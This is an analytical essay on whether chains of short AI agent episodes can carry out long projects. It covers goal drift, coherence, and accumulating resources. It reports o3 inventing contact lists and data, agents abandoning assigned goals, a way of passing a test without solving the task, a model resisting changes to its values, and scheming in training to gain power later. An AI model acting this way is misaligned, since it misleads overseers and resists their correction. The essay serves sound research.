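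Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance on goals, measurements and tools, much of which he could reuse. During the runs, he reminded agents of their priorities, told them to keep going and asked them to clean up their code. He suspects that 15 minutes of advice a day would help a lot, because agents make mistakes that are obvious to a person who barely knows the project. He didn't say what the software projects were, and he judged the results himself, so nobody else can check his estimates.

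His second row is the most informative. The work was as easy to check as the software projects, but the agents completed only about a week of it. They mostly tried small adjustments and spent much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Easy checking kept them from making the results worse but didn't help them find a better approach.

### The end-of-2026 forecast

Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days, on reasonably difficult tasks that are easy to check and need few ideas. If we take two working years and two working days as examples of his figures, the 90% horizon is 250 times shorter than the 50% horizon. On METR's curve, with β between 0.8 and 1, it is 9 to 16 times shorter.

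With a factor that large, a project's length would be a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed. Greenblatt notes that the spread comes mostly from differences between tasks, not from random failures at any one task. Agents would almost always complete some two-year projects and almost always fail at some two-day ones. Anyone planning to use such an agent, or worried about someone else using it, would need to know whether the project is one that agents can reliably complete.

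METR's published time horizons can't confirm or rule out the forecast because they become unreliable above 16 hours and cover other kinds of task. *ProgramBench* is more relevant because it tests rebuilding existing software, which Greenblatt found AIs especially good at. The single GPT-5.6 Sol agent that Lyu and colleagues tested did a lot of work in about 39 minutes, but a replacement program that fails a quarter of its tests isn't finished. This result makes the forecast plausible for the amount of work, but doesn't show whether the forecast holds for whole projects. METR later found that models lagged on work requiring judgment, which also fits Greenblatt's distinction between kinds of task.

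### An endless relay of people

Even if an agent completes a one-year project, its success might reflect the nature of the project more than the agent's ability. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Greenblatt's post proposed a different measure of project length for agents that can use a lot of computing. By this measure, a project's real length is the smallest *T* at which an unlimited supply of people could complete it if each worked on it for only *T* hours and then left.

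The commenter's main example was rebuilding a program that already exists and has tests. A newcomer can pick a failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, write the missing code and use the other tests to check that nothing else broke. Many people could do this one after another without anyone needing to understand the whole program. Searching for security flaws is similar because different people can look in different places and then concentrate on the most promising leads. On this measure, the commenter thought, the projects in Greenblatt's post might be only a few days or a week long.

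A huge team of newcomers would probably make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover and write code that is hard to maintain. The commenter saw roughly this pattern in programs that AIs had rebuilt.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought it reasonably likely that the horizon measured this way was a few days. But he objected to allowing unlimited labour, since his estimate was for AIs whose computing costs 1% to 100% of what people would cost for the same work. He suggested a precise definition, now called the *decomposed time horizon*. An AI has a decomposed horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team in which each person works for one week before someone else takes over. The team's total labour can't exceed about 100 times what the task would normally need.

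For the six-month project, the cap allows 100,000 hours of labour, or 2,500 people working one 40-hour week each. Most of that time could go into reading. If a turn lasts *T* hours and a newcomer needs *r* of them to get up to speed, then the relay needs

T / (T − r)

times as much labour as a single person, assuming that people then work at the normal speed. With a turn of 40 hours and a reading time of 20, the relay takes twice the labour. With 36 hours of reading, it takes ten times the labour, and it reaches the cap at 39.6 hours. Beyond 40 hours, no amount of labour is enough, because everyone leaves before they can contribute anything.

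Newcomers are slower even after they have read the notes, which also uses up part of the cap. If they take 18 times as long as people who know the project, the upper end of what Kwa and colleagues measured, then reading can take only about 82% of each turn. Whether a project can be cut into short pieces therefore depends on how the reading time compares with the length of a turn. A small but tangled project can take longer to read up on than a long one made of separate parts.

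Greenblatt thinks an AI with a decomposed horizon of one week might speed up AI research a lot, while an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less. An AI that equals a relay of people working one-week turns can do everything the relay can, including many projects that would take one person years. Because AIs read so quickly, they could also spend far less time than people reading the written records, in which case the human comparison would underestimate them.

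The commenter agreed that large effects were possible, perhaps even with the time horizons AI had then, but thought they would look different. If the gains come from dividing up work, AI should help most with tasks that divide easily, learn less on the job, and need close human involvement for longer. An AI's completion of one year-long project would then not show that it could do others.

Another participant applied a similar idea to AI research, suggesting that agents might speed up work researchers would have done within two years anyway but barely affect discoveries 15 years away. The reader who doubted that fast undergraduate reasoning adds up to a fifty-year mathematician made nearly the same point in 2023. Both are guesses about how often research depends on an idea that many small improvements won't produce.

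### Ten-minute turns

People have tried a relay with very short turns, in an experiment called Relay. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, studied *factored cognition*, the idea that a group can solve a hard problem when each member sees only a small, self-contained part. Ought (2018) described Relay as an exploratory project with its own web application. It ran from September to November 2018, according to *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a later account by its organisers.

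Each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, often a mathematical one, then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen the problem. The groups solved some problems, but they were less efficient than one person working alone. One organiser later said it was hard to conclude much, because the groups' difficulties might have come from the problems, the players or the software. Ten minutes is also far shorter than the turns Greenblatt and the commenter had in mind.

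One player reported sometimes opening a ten-page document that listed everything others had tried, with no clear next step, and needing the full ten minutes to read it. In those cases *r* was as long as *T*, so the turn added nothing. On a problem about prime numbers, by contrast, an earlier player had worked out that the solution needed a fast test of whether a number is prime. The next player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Finding a bug often couldn't be handed off this way, because it required understanding both the problem and the code.

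Players therefore sometimes helped most by writing a good next step rather than code. At least one group deliberately spent whole turns reorganising the notes. A planner in Cursor's browser project had much the same job, but could keep it for longer than ten minutes.

More explanation doesn't always help the next person. The organisers compared their relay with an experiment in which people took turns improving a tool and could pass only limited information to the next person. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse. The experiment's researchers suspected that a theory made people stop experimenting too soon. A chain of agents could have the same problem if an early instance writes down a convincing but wrong explanation, since later instances may never test it.

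### Work without a cheap check

Code that passes its tests may still need work before a software project can use it. METR (2025) gave early-2025 agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't use as it was, because of missing tests, formatting problems or generally poor quality. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how useful agents are in practice. The problem isn't specific to those older models. Greenblatt still found low code quality in his 2026 runs, even though the projects were easy to check.

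Low-quality code matters more in a chain than in a single task, because later episodes have to build on it. Suppose that every piece of the six-month project passes its tests but makes each later piece take 1% longer. After 250 four-hour pieces, the next piece would take about 12 times as long, or 48 hours, far beyond the agent's horizon. The whole project would take more than four times the planned labour. If each piece made later ones only 0.1% slower, the last pieces would take 28% longer, which is tolerable. These percentages are illustrative, but a chain can fail this way even if every piece passes its tests. Cleaning up the code between features would slow this growth, but Greenblatt's agents didn't do it reliably, even when told to.

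Many requirements are also hard to express as a test. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* contrasts what a program should do, which people can usually write down and test, with qualities such as speed, ease of use, accessibility and some kinds of security. Employees learn these requirements over time, and often nobody writes them down. They also involve compromises, such as whether simpler code is worth a slightly longer loading time. A worker that sees only one assignment can't make that choice well unless the planner anticipates it. A test of correct output also doesn't measure speed. One reader of Greenblatt's post, citing a published comparison, complained that the compiler built by sixteen Claude instances was over 100,000 times slower than an established compiler, though that figure is the reader's summary.

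Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* extends this argument to projects in general. People use some high-level skills throughout the working day that don't appear on a to-do list, such as noticing, while fixing a small bug, that the feature it belongs to is no longer needed. Testing an agent on each of a project's tasks misses these skills. This doesn't show that a chain of agents can't have them. A planner could regularly review the whole project, as Cursor's root planner did, but it would need good judgment, which those tests don't measure.

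Open-ended research combines all of these difficulties. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both case studies. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases can't give a success rate, and authors may judge harshly when a result differs from their own. Still, the agents managed the engineering, which divides into steps that either run or don't, and failed at the part where no program could check how well they were doing.

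Greenblatt makes a similar distinction within AI research. Agents can write a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification, because they can compare it with a slow, correct version at small scale. They can also build internal tools or try out scaffolds against a cheap benchmark. But when they try to speed up a full-scale training run, only an expensive experiment can show whether a change has harmed the model. He thinks most research at AI companies needs either expensive checks or good judgment about which experiment to run and what its result means. He expects that judgment to improve more slowly than agents' general abilities.

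Successive models can all fail to produce an acceptable research result while each comes closer than the last, so rejections alone are a poor guide to progress. Anyone tracking such work would learn more from scoring a list of specific requirements one at a time than from a single verdict on whether the result was useful. Such a list can also turn part of a hard-to-check project into pieces that an agent can check itself.

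Some checks may divide into short pieces even when the work doesn't. By October 2019, Ought had moved from dividing up problems to dividing up the evaluation of experts' work (*What we do and why*, 2019). In an experiment Ought reported in January 2020, people judged short arguments about film reviews. Each person saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. They could reject a false claim when the argument for it contained an implausible step, but this worked only in some cases. Someone had already divided each argument into steps when writing it. An error in how two sensible-looking steps fit together would be harder to find this way.

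### What makes a project divisible

Four properties seem to decide whether short pieces can make up a whole project. Someone must be able to check each piece with little effort. The pieces must have small interfaces, meaning a worker needs to know little about the other pieces to do its own. Mistakes must be reversible, so that a later episode can repair them. And someone must know a workable plan before the work starts. The table gives rough judgments for different kinds of projects.

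| Project | Cheap check on each piece | Small interfaces | Reversible mistakes | Plan known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi, as MAKER solved it | Yes, by voting | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rebuilding an existing program | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Finding security flaws in one's own copy of a program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repairing a system with entangled faults | Yes | No | Yes | No |
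| Open-ended research | Rarely | Varies | Mostly | No |
| Fermat's last theorem before 1986 | Only for correctness | Unknown | Yes | No |

A project doesn't need all four. MAKER couldn't undo a move, but its error rate after voting was so low that it didn't have to. Nobody knows in advance where a program's security flaws are, but searchers don't need a plan if they can divide up the code and recognise a flaw once they find it. Easy checks can therefore replace a plan if small steps lead towards the goal. They aren't enough for projects such as entangled repairs, where a test reveals each fault but every worker still has to learn the history before fixing it.

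The last row shows that "easy to check" can refer to whether a step is correct or to whether it brings the project closer to completion. A mathematician can check whether a step in a proof is correct, but before 1986 nobody could tell whether a correct result about elliptic curves would help to prove Fermat's theorem. When an agent makes a failing compiler test pass without breaking the others, the code is more correct and the project is closer to completion. In research, correct steps are often useless, so a chain of agents could check every piece and still make no progress. A planner for such a project needs to estimate how close a result is to the goal, which takes judgment.

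Whether mistakes can be undone depends on where the work happens as well as on what it involves. An agent looking for flaws in its own copy of a program can fail a thousand times with little consequence. If it attacks a live system, one clumsy attempt may alert the owner, who can then fix the flaw or block the attacker. The two projects may use the same skills and take equally long, but only the first lets agents keep trying until something works.

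People can also change these properties. Carlini made the Linux kernel divisible by finding a test that narrowed faults down to individual files. Clear boundaries between a program's parts shorten the reading time for every later worker, and rehearsing on a copy makes some mistakes reversible. So a project that cannot be divided today may become divisible after a few weeks of preparation. This preparation often requires someone to understand the whole project, at least for a while, which may be the hardest part for a chain of short episodes.

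## What would keep many episodes working towards one goal?

A project that divides neatly into short pieces can still fail if the episodes work towards different goals. A single instance partly avoids this because its earlier decisions stay in its context window. Instances that share no context need another way to achieve what Chen and colleagues call coherence, which means keeping an agent's actions consistent with one goal and one plan even as the plan changes.

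### Six conditions for coherence

Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, describe a ten-day run at Salesforce in which an agent reproduced a published machine-learning result. A person looked in once a day. The main agent woke 211 times, lost its context 47 times and handed work to more than 400 worker sessions. That run illustrates the first five of six things a chain seems to need:

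1. Something has to start the next episode. At Salesforce, a clock started a fresh session after an interval that the previous session had chosen.
2. Successors need a record of the goal that they treat as binding. The person's answers to the agent's questions became "standing decisions", which every session read when it woke.
3. The account of progress has to be true. Every number in the project's files had to name the file it came from, so a later session could look it up.
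4. Records that conflict need a rule for which one counts. The agent kept a short checkpoint and a journal that it could add to but not rewrite. If the journal was newer, the journal won.
5. Instances need grounds for trusting the notes. At set points, a reviewer that had not seen the earlier conversation read the plan and the evidence. Its 30 reviews produced seven critical findings, and one review exposed a way to pass a test without solving the task.
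6. Each instance has to read the goal in the same way. In a trading simulation, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise profit. GPT-5-mini often left money in old holdings that worked against that goal, until the instructions said explicitly that old holdings counted too.

The Salesforce agent succeeded, but a single run can't show which of these safeguards it needed. Nijkamp and colleagues call it an existence proof. One incident suggests that written rules are less reliable than software enforcement. A worker that was watching a job stopped before the job had finished, which could leave expensive machines idle. A rule against this was added to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. The problem didn't recur after a software guard blocked such workers from stopping.

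Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, ran a controlled test of a binding goal record. Their scaffold keeps the user's original request and checks the finished result against it in a separate pass once all the pieces are done. On 104 everyday tasks, such as researching and writing a report, the average score was 0.771 without the check and 0.804 with it, and the check added only about two minutes to a 28-minute run. Dividing the task into pieces gave the same gain on its own, and the two together reached 0.821 in about 54 minutes. The check led to repairs in only about 4% of cases, so chance may account for part of its gain. Nobody has run a comparable test on a project that lasts months.

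### Where the goal can reside

The goal of a chain can come from written instructions, from a person or program that restarts the agents, or from the model's training. Real systems usually combine the first two. The table shows what an instance has to do under each arrangement.

| Where the goal resides | What each instance has to do | What would end the project |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Read them and follow them for one episode | Someone changes or deletes the instructions |
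| A person or program that restarts agents | Carry out the prompt it receives | The person or program stops |
| The trained model | Pursue the goal in every episode without being told | Someone retrains the model or stops every copy |

Suppose that a scheduling program starts a new instance whenever the last one stops and tells it to read the goal file, do the next item, test it and update the progress file. The six-month project might take 250 such episodes. The long-term aim is in the file and the schedule, so no instance needs to want the project finished or have any preference about what happens after its own episode. Each one only has to follow its instructions, which include leaving good notes. Salesforce's scaffold made sure that notes were written by keeping each session open until it had written its checkpoint.

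A project organised this way is also easy to redirect, because whoever can edit the file or switch off the program controls it. If training had instead given the model a lasting aim, deleting the file would not remove that aim. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, so each new instance would start with the aim. The instances would not need a written goal, but they would still need something to start them and a record of what the others had done.

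Written instructions also depend on the model, though over a much shorter time, because each instance only has to keep following them until its episode ends. Researchers have tested whether agents do this.

### Drift within a single run

Goal drift happens when an agent's actions gradually move away from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In each step, which represents one quarter, the agent sees new prices and buys or sells shares. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, tells the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The two goals call for different shares, so the researchers could infer the agent's priorities from its purchases.

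In the first test, the agent received emails from unhappy clients and news about more successful rivals. These gave it reasons to pursue the other goal, but no order to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that went to the right companies without this pressure, minus the share with it. If an agent put 80% there without pressure and 60% with it, its score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran each setting 20 times with four models from 2024.

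When the system prompt simply stated the profit goal, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With the emissions goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. For these models, a stronger prompt that told the agent this was its only goal and to ignore the other one significantly reduced drift in every case.

The second test is closer to a long project, where an agent spends weeks on something that is only a means to the final goal. The system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until it reached a target, then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when the first phase lasted only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after a first phase of 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens. Its only lapse was keeping some of the old shares in the hardest setting. All the models were more likely to keep old holdings than to make new purchases that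 broke the rules. In a chain of episodes, the equivalent would be an instance that starts the right new work but never removes what earlier instances built for a goal that no longer applies.

Arike and colleagues then tested what causes the drift. When they replaced the whole first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main problem. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with meaningless text, drift rose as the phase got longer. They concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of behaviour already in their context, but they call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

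If agents drift because they have read hundreds of examples of an agent pursuing something else, short episodes could reduce drift, since a fresh instance reads the goal without those examples. That benefit disappears if the handoff includes the whole record.

### Drift that successors inherit

Menon and colleagues repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, every model showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure.

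They then gave each new model the full record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten more steps. The system prompt still stated the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently. When the inherited record contained a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

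A rough calculation shows why a long chain depends more on whether successors inherit drift than on how often drift begins. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of leaving the goal in each episode. If an instance that inherits drift returns to the goal 80% of the time, the chain will be on course in about 98% of its episodes, however long it gets. This is the repair formula with drift as the error. If successors always inherit the drift, the chance that the chain is still on course after 250 episodes is 0.98^250, or about 0.6%. These rates are illustrative, but they suggest that developers should test how well a model recovers from a predecessor's drift as well as how well it keeps to a goal when it inherits none.

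An agent can also stick too closely to the record it inherits. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons at length switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. If a client changed a project's goal in month three, a chain of agents might keep working towards the old one.

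A model's tendency to obey its system prompt over a contradictory user message did not predict these results. Qwen3-235B was among the most obedient models in a short test of this, but among the most prone to drift. Results also depended on the setting. In a second simulation, agents ranked emergency-room patients under instructions to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths pushed them to put the sickest first. Most models given GPT-4o mini's record there recovered fully. The researchers suspect the simpler task made recovery easier, but note that models may prefer one of the two goals.

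In both studies, the successor received complete records in which the competing goal was explicit. Short notes would give it fewer examples to copy, but also less information for spotting mistakes. Neither study tested notes, so the evidence on them is mostly observational.

### Weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment run by AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do. Agents from several companies each get a computer and internet access, and they share a group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the organisers set 16 goals between April and December 2025, such as raising money for charity, and that 19 models took part. Each goal was given 20 to 80 hours of running time over one to four weeks. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the project has since grown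 to 27 agents running eight hours a day.

AI Digest's *How the AI Village works* describes a chain of episodes much like those in the coding projects. When a session ends, the agent writes down what to remember, and the scaffold adds this to the agent's memory and starts a new session. If the memory gets too long, the scaffold prompts the agent to shorten it. The memory carries over from one goal to the next. The organisers choose each goal, but the agents write their own account of progress.

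OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned the assigned goal to work on spreadsheets nobody had asked for, and so did GPT-5, sometimes for weeks. The organisers restated the goal in the agents' prompts and each session began afresh, so a trained tendency seems to have recurred in one episode after another. Such a tendency can make episodes consistent with each other even when they don't serve the goal.

False notes did even more damage. While the agents were organising an event, o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. The other agents believed it, and searching for the list and doing work based on it wasted more than eight hours. Tekofsky also reports that o3 would fill gaps with invented placeholder data and later treat the data as real. This mistake is easy to make in a chain, because a successor sees the number but not that its predecessor made it up. Salesforce's rule that every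 number must be listed with its source would have exposed both mistakes.

Notes can also change meaning when an agent rewrites them. During a fundraiser in 2026, Gemini 3.1 noted that it should avoid some discussion threads because agents were only talking to themselves there. When it later shortened its memory, the note became an incorrect warning that those threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation", and later instances followed it. Tekofsky (*More capable AI, less money raised*, 2026) traced the warning back to the original entry.

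Models got better at staying on task during 2025. GPT-5.2 hadn't shown o3's habits by the end of the year, and Claude Opus 4.5 worked almost twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But even the later agents often became less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks. The 2026 fundraiser raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before, although the agents were far more capable. Tekofsky mainly blames a smaller human audience, since viewers had been the main donors and could no longer join the chat. The agents also mostly promoted the fundraiser to other AI agents, which is a poor way to raise money, and their notes didn't correct the mistake.

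These observations did not come from controlled tests. Each model had one instance and one continuous memory, so nobody can tell whether a fresh copy would have behaved the same way. When the organisers gave a single agent one of the Village's goals, it usually did about as well as the whole group.

### Do longer runs fail in less consistent ways?

An agent might depart from its goal in the same direction every time or in a different direction each time. Over a chain of hundreds of episodes, consistent departures add up, while scattered ones partly cancel out and a check against the goal can catch them one at a time.

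Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter between attempts. Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when its mistakes follow no pattern.

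Researchers gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 attempts per question in most tests. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because hard questions might simply produce more scattered answers, the researchers also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but less consistent.

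Larger models became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, their mistakes became somewhat more scattered, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts helped, with variance falling in proportion to their number. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

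Critics accepted that longer reasoning goes with more scatter but doubted the conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* notes that incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost never wrong, yet over 99.9% of its error is variance. A highly capable system could have that score and still reliably pursue a harmful goal. A commenter writing as one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the results' implications for AI safety.

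*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length. A longer chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers to a question. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of the question, whichever model was answering. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

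The results therefore give some reason to expect that agents' mistakes will become less predictable as episodes get longer. They don't show whether a chain would keep to one goal, because each attempt in the tests was a separate run at a fixed question. Coherence in a chain depends on whether each episode's actions fit with those of the episode before.

### Why copies of one model can disagree

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they can agree more easily. They learned the same conventions and are likely to fill gaps in an ambiguous instruction in similar ways, so a note that is clear to one copy will usually be clear to another. They should also be better than strangers at predicting what each other will do without asking. Some of this similarity extends across models. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that when the AI Village asked its agents to improve their own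 memories, they independently arrived at nearly identical designs.

But weights determine only how likely each response is, and scaffolds usually choose among the likely responses at random. In one example from Hägele and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. Menon and colleagues found that most models varied considerably between runs after reading the same record of drift, so one copy might recover while another kept drifting.

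METR found that a model's repeated attempts at one task usually all succeeded or all failed. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding, because two attempts can fail for different reasons. Hägele and colleagues counted which tests a program passed, while METR recorded only success or failure. A project could have both problems if every copy fails at the same piece and each leaves different errors for the next one.

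Differences in context also make copies act differently. In the Village, Gemini 2.5 had noted several faults in the software it was using, and then mistook its own misplaced clicks for new faults. A copy with the same weights but an empty memory might not have made that mistake. Copies can also have the same kind of goal but want different outcomes, like two runners who each want to win the same race. If training taught a model to seek a high score for its current episode, each copy would seek its own score. Such copies might cooperate when the scoring rewards it, but their shared weights would not make one care about the next one's score.

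Instances with identical weights also don't automatically know what the others are doing. In Khatua and colleagues' tests, pairs of agents running the same model still ignored each other's messages and broke their promises. Even perfect copies therefore need shared records and checks.

### Goals that reach beyond a training episode

A trained model could hold a goal across episodes only if training had produced such a goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether an AI might behave well during training to gain power later. Such an AI would need to care about what happens after its training episode ends.

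The main argument against expecting such goals is that training doesn't require them. No reward can depend on events after the scoring. Training also penalises a model that gives up reward within the episode for a later goal, though a model with a long-term goal could avoid this penalty by earning the reward to protect that goal. Carlsmith thinks this argument applies equally to five-minute and year-long episodes. A model trained on month-long tasks still gets no signal about the distant future.

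He nevertheless thinks that long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks would be used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at modeling them. If training then happened to produce a long-term goal, the model would already have the habits needed to act on it. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition, which he says he can't justify, that a model trained to care about a whole year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes.

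Short episodes carry a different risk if developers use them to teach long-term aims. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year to give each reward. It could instead reward short-term behaviour that a supervisor expects to raise profit later. The model might then come to care about next year's profit, or about impressing the supervisor. Supervisors can also misjudge which long-term goal they are rewarding. They may see that a plan will probably make the company successful but miss the harm it will do to others. A reward based on the actual outcome could take that harm into account. Carlsmith thinks this makes it easier to instil a dangerous goal by accident.

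A good supervisor would reduce that danger. If the supervisor reliably recognises behaviour that leads to long-term profit, a model that pursues profit does as well as one that only pretends to, without the effort of pretending. Carlsmith still thinks that models trained this way would be at risk of scheming.

He also expects that as tasks get longer, developers will move away from such training and build agents out of models not trained directly on the long-term goal. Chains that get their aim from files and schedules are agents of this kind. He thinks such agents could still behave in some of the ways that make schemers dangerous, but they would not be schemers in his sense.

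Carlsmith's argument is based on how training works, not on experiments, and the goal-drift studies can't settle it because their goals came from prompts. Arike and colleagues do point to a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others in which a model sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values without being prompted to. A model's future values matter only after the current episode, so this is some evidence that ordinary training can produce concerns that extend beyond that episode, but it doesn't show that a model would pursue a project over hundreds of episodes.

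### Short training and long tasks

Researchers have separately tested whether short training can produce the *ability* to do long tasks. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2026 paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, describes tasks that used the same rules and reasoning and differed only in how many actions they took. Longer tasks alone made training unstable, partly because a model rarely succeeded by chance. The researchers shortened the tasks by combining several steps into one action or by setting subgoals. Models trained this way did better on longer versions of the tasks, which included Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and finding things on websites.

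This ability doesn't always carry over to longer tasks. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model trained on four-step tasks completed all of them, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step ones. The longer tasks also produced more files to keep track of, so the number of steps may not be the only cause of the drop. *h1* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why transfer might be partial. In its simplified setup, training on short tasks makes a model more likely to get through the early steps of a long one, but can't improve a skill that only the later steps require. Gradually lengthening the tasks solves this with far less data than starting with the longest ones.

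None of these results is about goals. A model that learned on short puzzles and then solves a long one can keep applying the rules, but it may have no goal that extends beyond the puzzle. However, if short tasks are enough to teach long ones, developers have less reason to use the month-long episodes that Carlsmith thinks make lasting goals more likely.

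## Can many small tasks build up large resources?

The projects considered so far were plans, whose pieces have to fit together and serve the same goal. Agents can also make a simpler kind of progress by adding to a *stock*, a quantity that keeps its value between episodes, such as money in a bank account.

If the agent with a four-hour horizon takes on 250 unrelated four-hour paid jobs, it should earn money from about 125 of them. If its failures are independent, the number will almost certainly be between 100 and 150. If the 250 jobs were instead steps in one plan, with no checks or repairs, the chance of getting them all right would be 1 in 2^250, or effectively zero.

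Building up a resource such as money also requires passing much less information between episodes than a single long project does. The bank records the balance, so the next episode needs little more than a way to find a job. Most of the conditions for keeping many episodes on one goal no longer matter, though something must still start each episode. An episode that misreads its instructions wastes its own job but usually doesn't harm the others.

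An agent that is only adding to a total can also skip the kinds of work it usually fails at, whereas a plan may require one of those kinds.

Other resources don't build up as simply as money does. Rented computing power disappears when the payments stop. Separate programs can accumulate independently, but the features of a single program have to work together, and careless ones slow down later work. One bad episode can destroy a reputation built over many good jobs.

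### Growth and ruin

Suppose an account grows by 5% a week because its owner reinvests everything it earns. Each week also carries a 3% chance of losing everything, perhaps through a disastrous purchase or a lawsuit. If *r* is the weekly growth and *h* is the weekly chance of ruin, then after *t* weeks:

- the account has survived with probability (1 − h)^t
- it holds (1 + r)^t times the starting amount if it survived
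- its expected holding is ((1 + r)(1 − h))^t times the starting amount

After a year, the account has about a 21% chance of surviving. If it survives, it holds about 12.6 times its starting amount, so the average across surviving and empty accounts is about 2.6 times the starting amount. The typical account is empty by then, since the chance of survival falls below half after 23 weeks.

The expected holding grows only if

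(1 + r)(1 − h) > 1

If an agent's holdings grow 5% a week, its weekly chance of ruin must stay below about 4.8% for the expected holdings to grow. At a 5% chance of ruin, the expected holdings after a year would be 12% below the starting amount, even though an account that survived would have grown more than twelvefold. Reducing an agent's chance of ruin can therefore matter as much as increasing its growth rate.

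The example also assumes that more money always brings in more income, but a vending machine has only so many customers. If the account instead receives a fixed weekly income, with the same 3% risk of losing everything, its expected balance levels off at about 32 weeks' income. The agent would then need new places to invest for its resources to keep growing on average.

If the starting money is now divided equally among 100 accounts, the result depends on whether the same event can ruin many of them at once. The table shows the result after a year.

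| Cause of the 3% weekly risk | Chance that every account is empty | Average holding otherwise | Expected holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each account | About 1 in 10 billion | 2.6 times the start | 2.6 |
| 2% separate, 1% shared by all accounts | 41% | 4.4 times the start | 2.6 |
| Entirely shared | 79% | 12.6 times the start | 2.6 |

Spreading the money across 100 accounts doesn't change the expected total, but it makes the result far more predictable if the accounts' risks are separate. If the risks are entirely shared, 100 accounts are no safer than one. Accounts run by copies of the same model would probably share many risks, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. After its first experiment with an AI shopkeeper, Anthropic warned that agents based on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons, with effects that spread through the economy.

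### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, tested whether agents could keep a simple business going. Each agent started with $500 of simulated money and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent emailed suppliers, set prices and sent a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. Language models wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales, which fell when prices were too high. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its record, but it could keep notes in three kinds of database.

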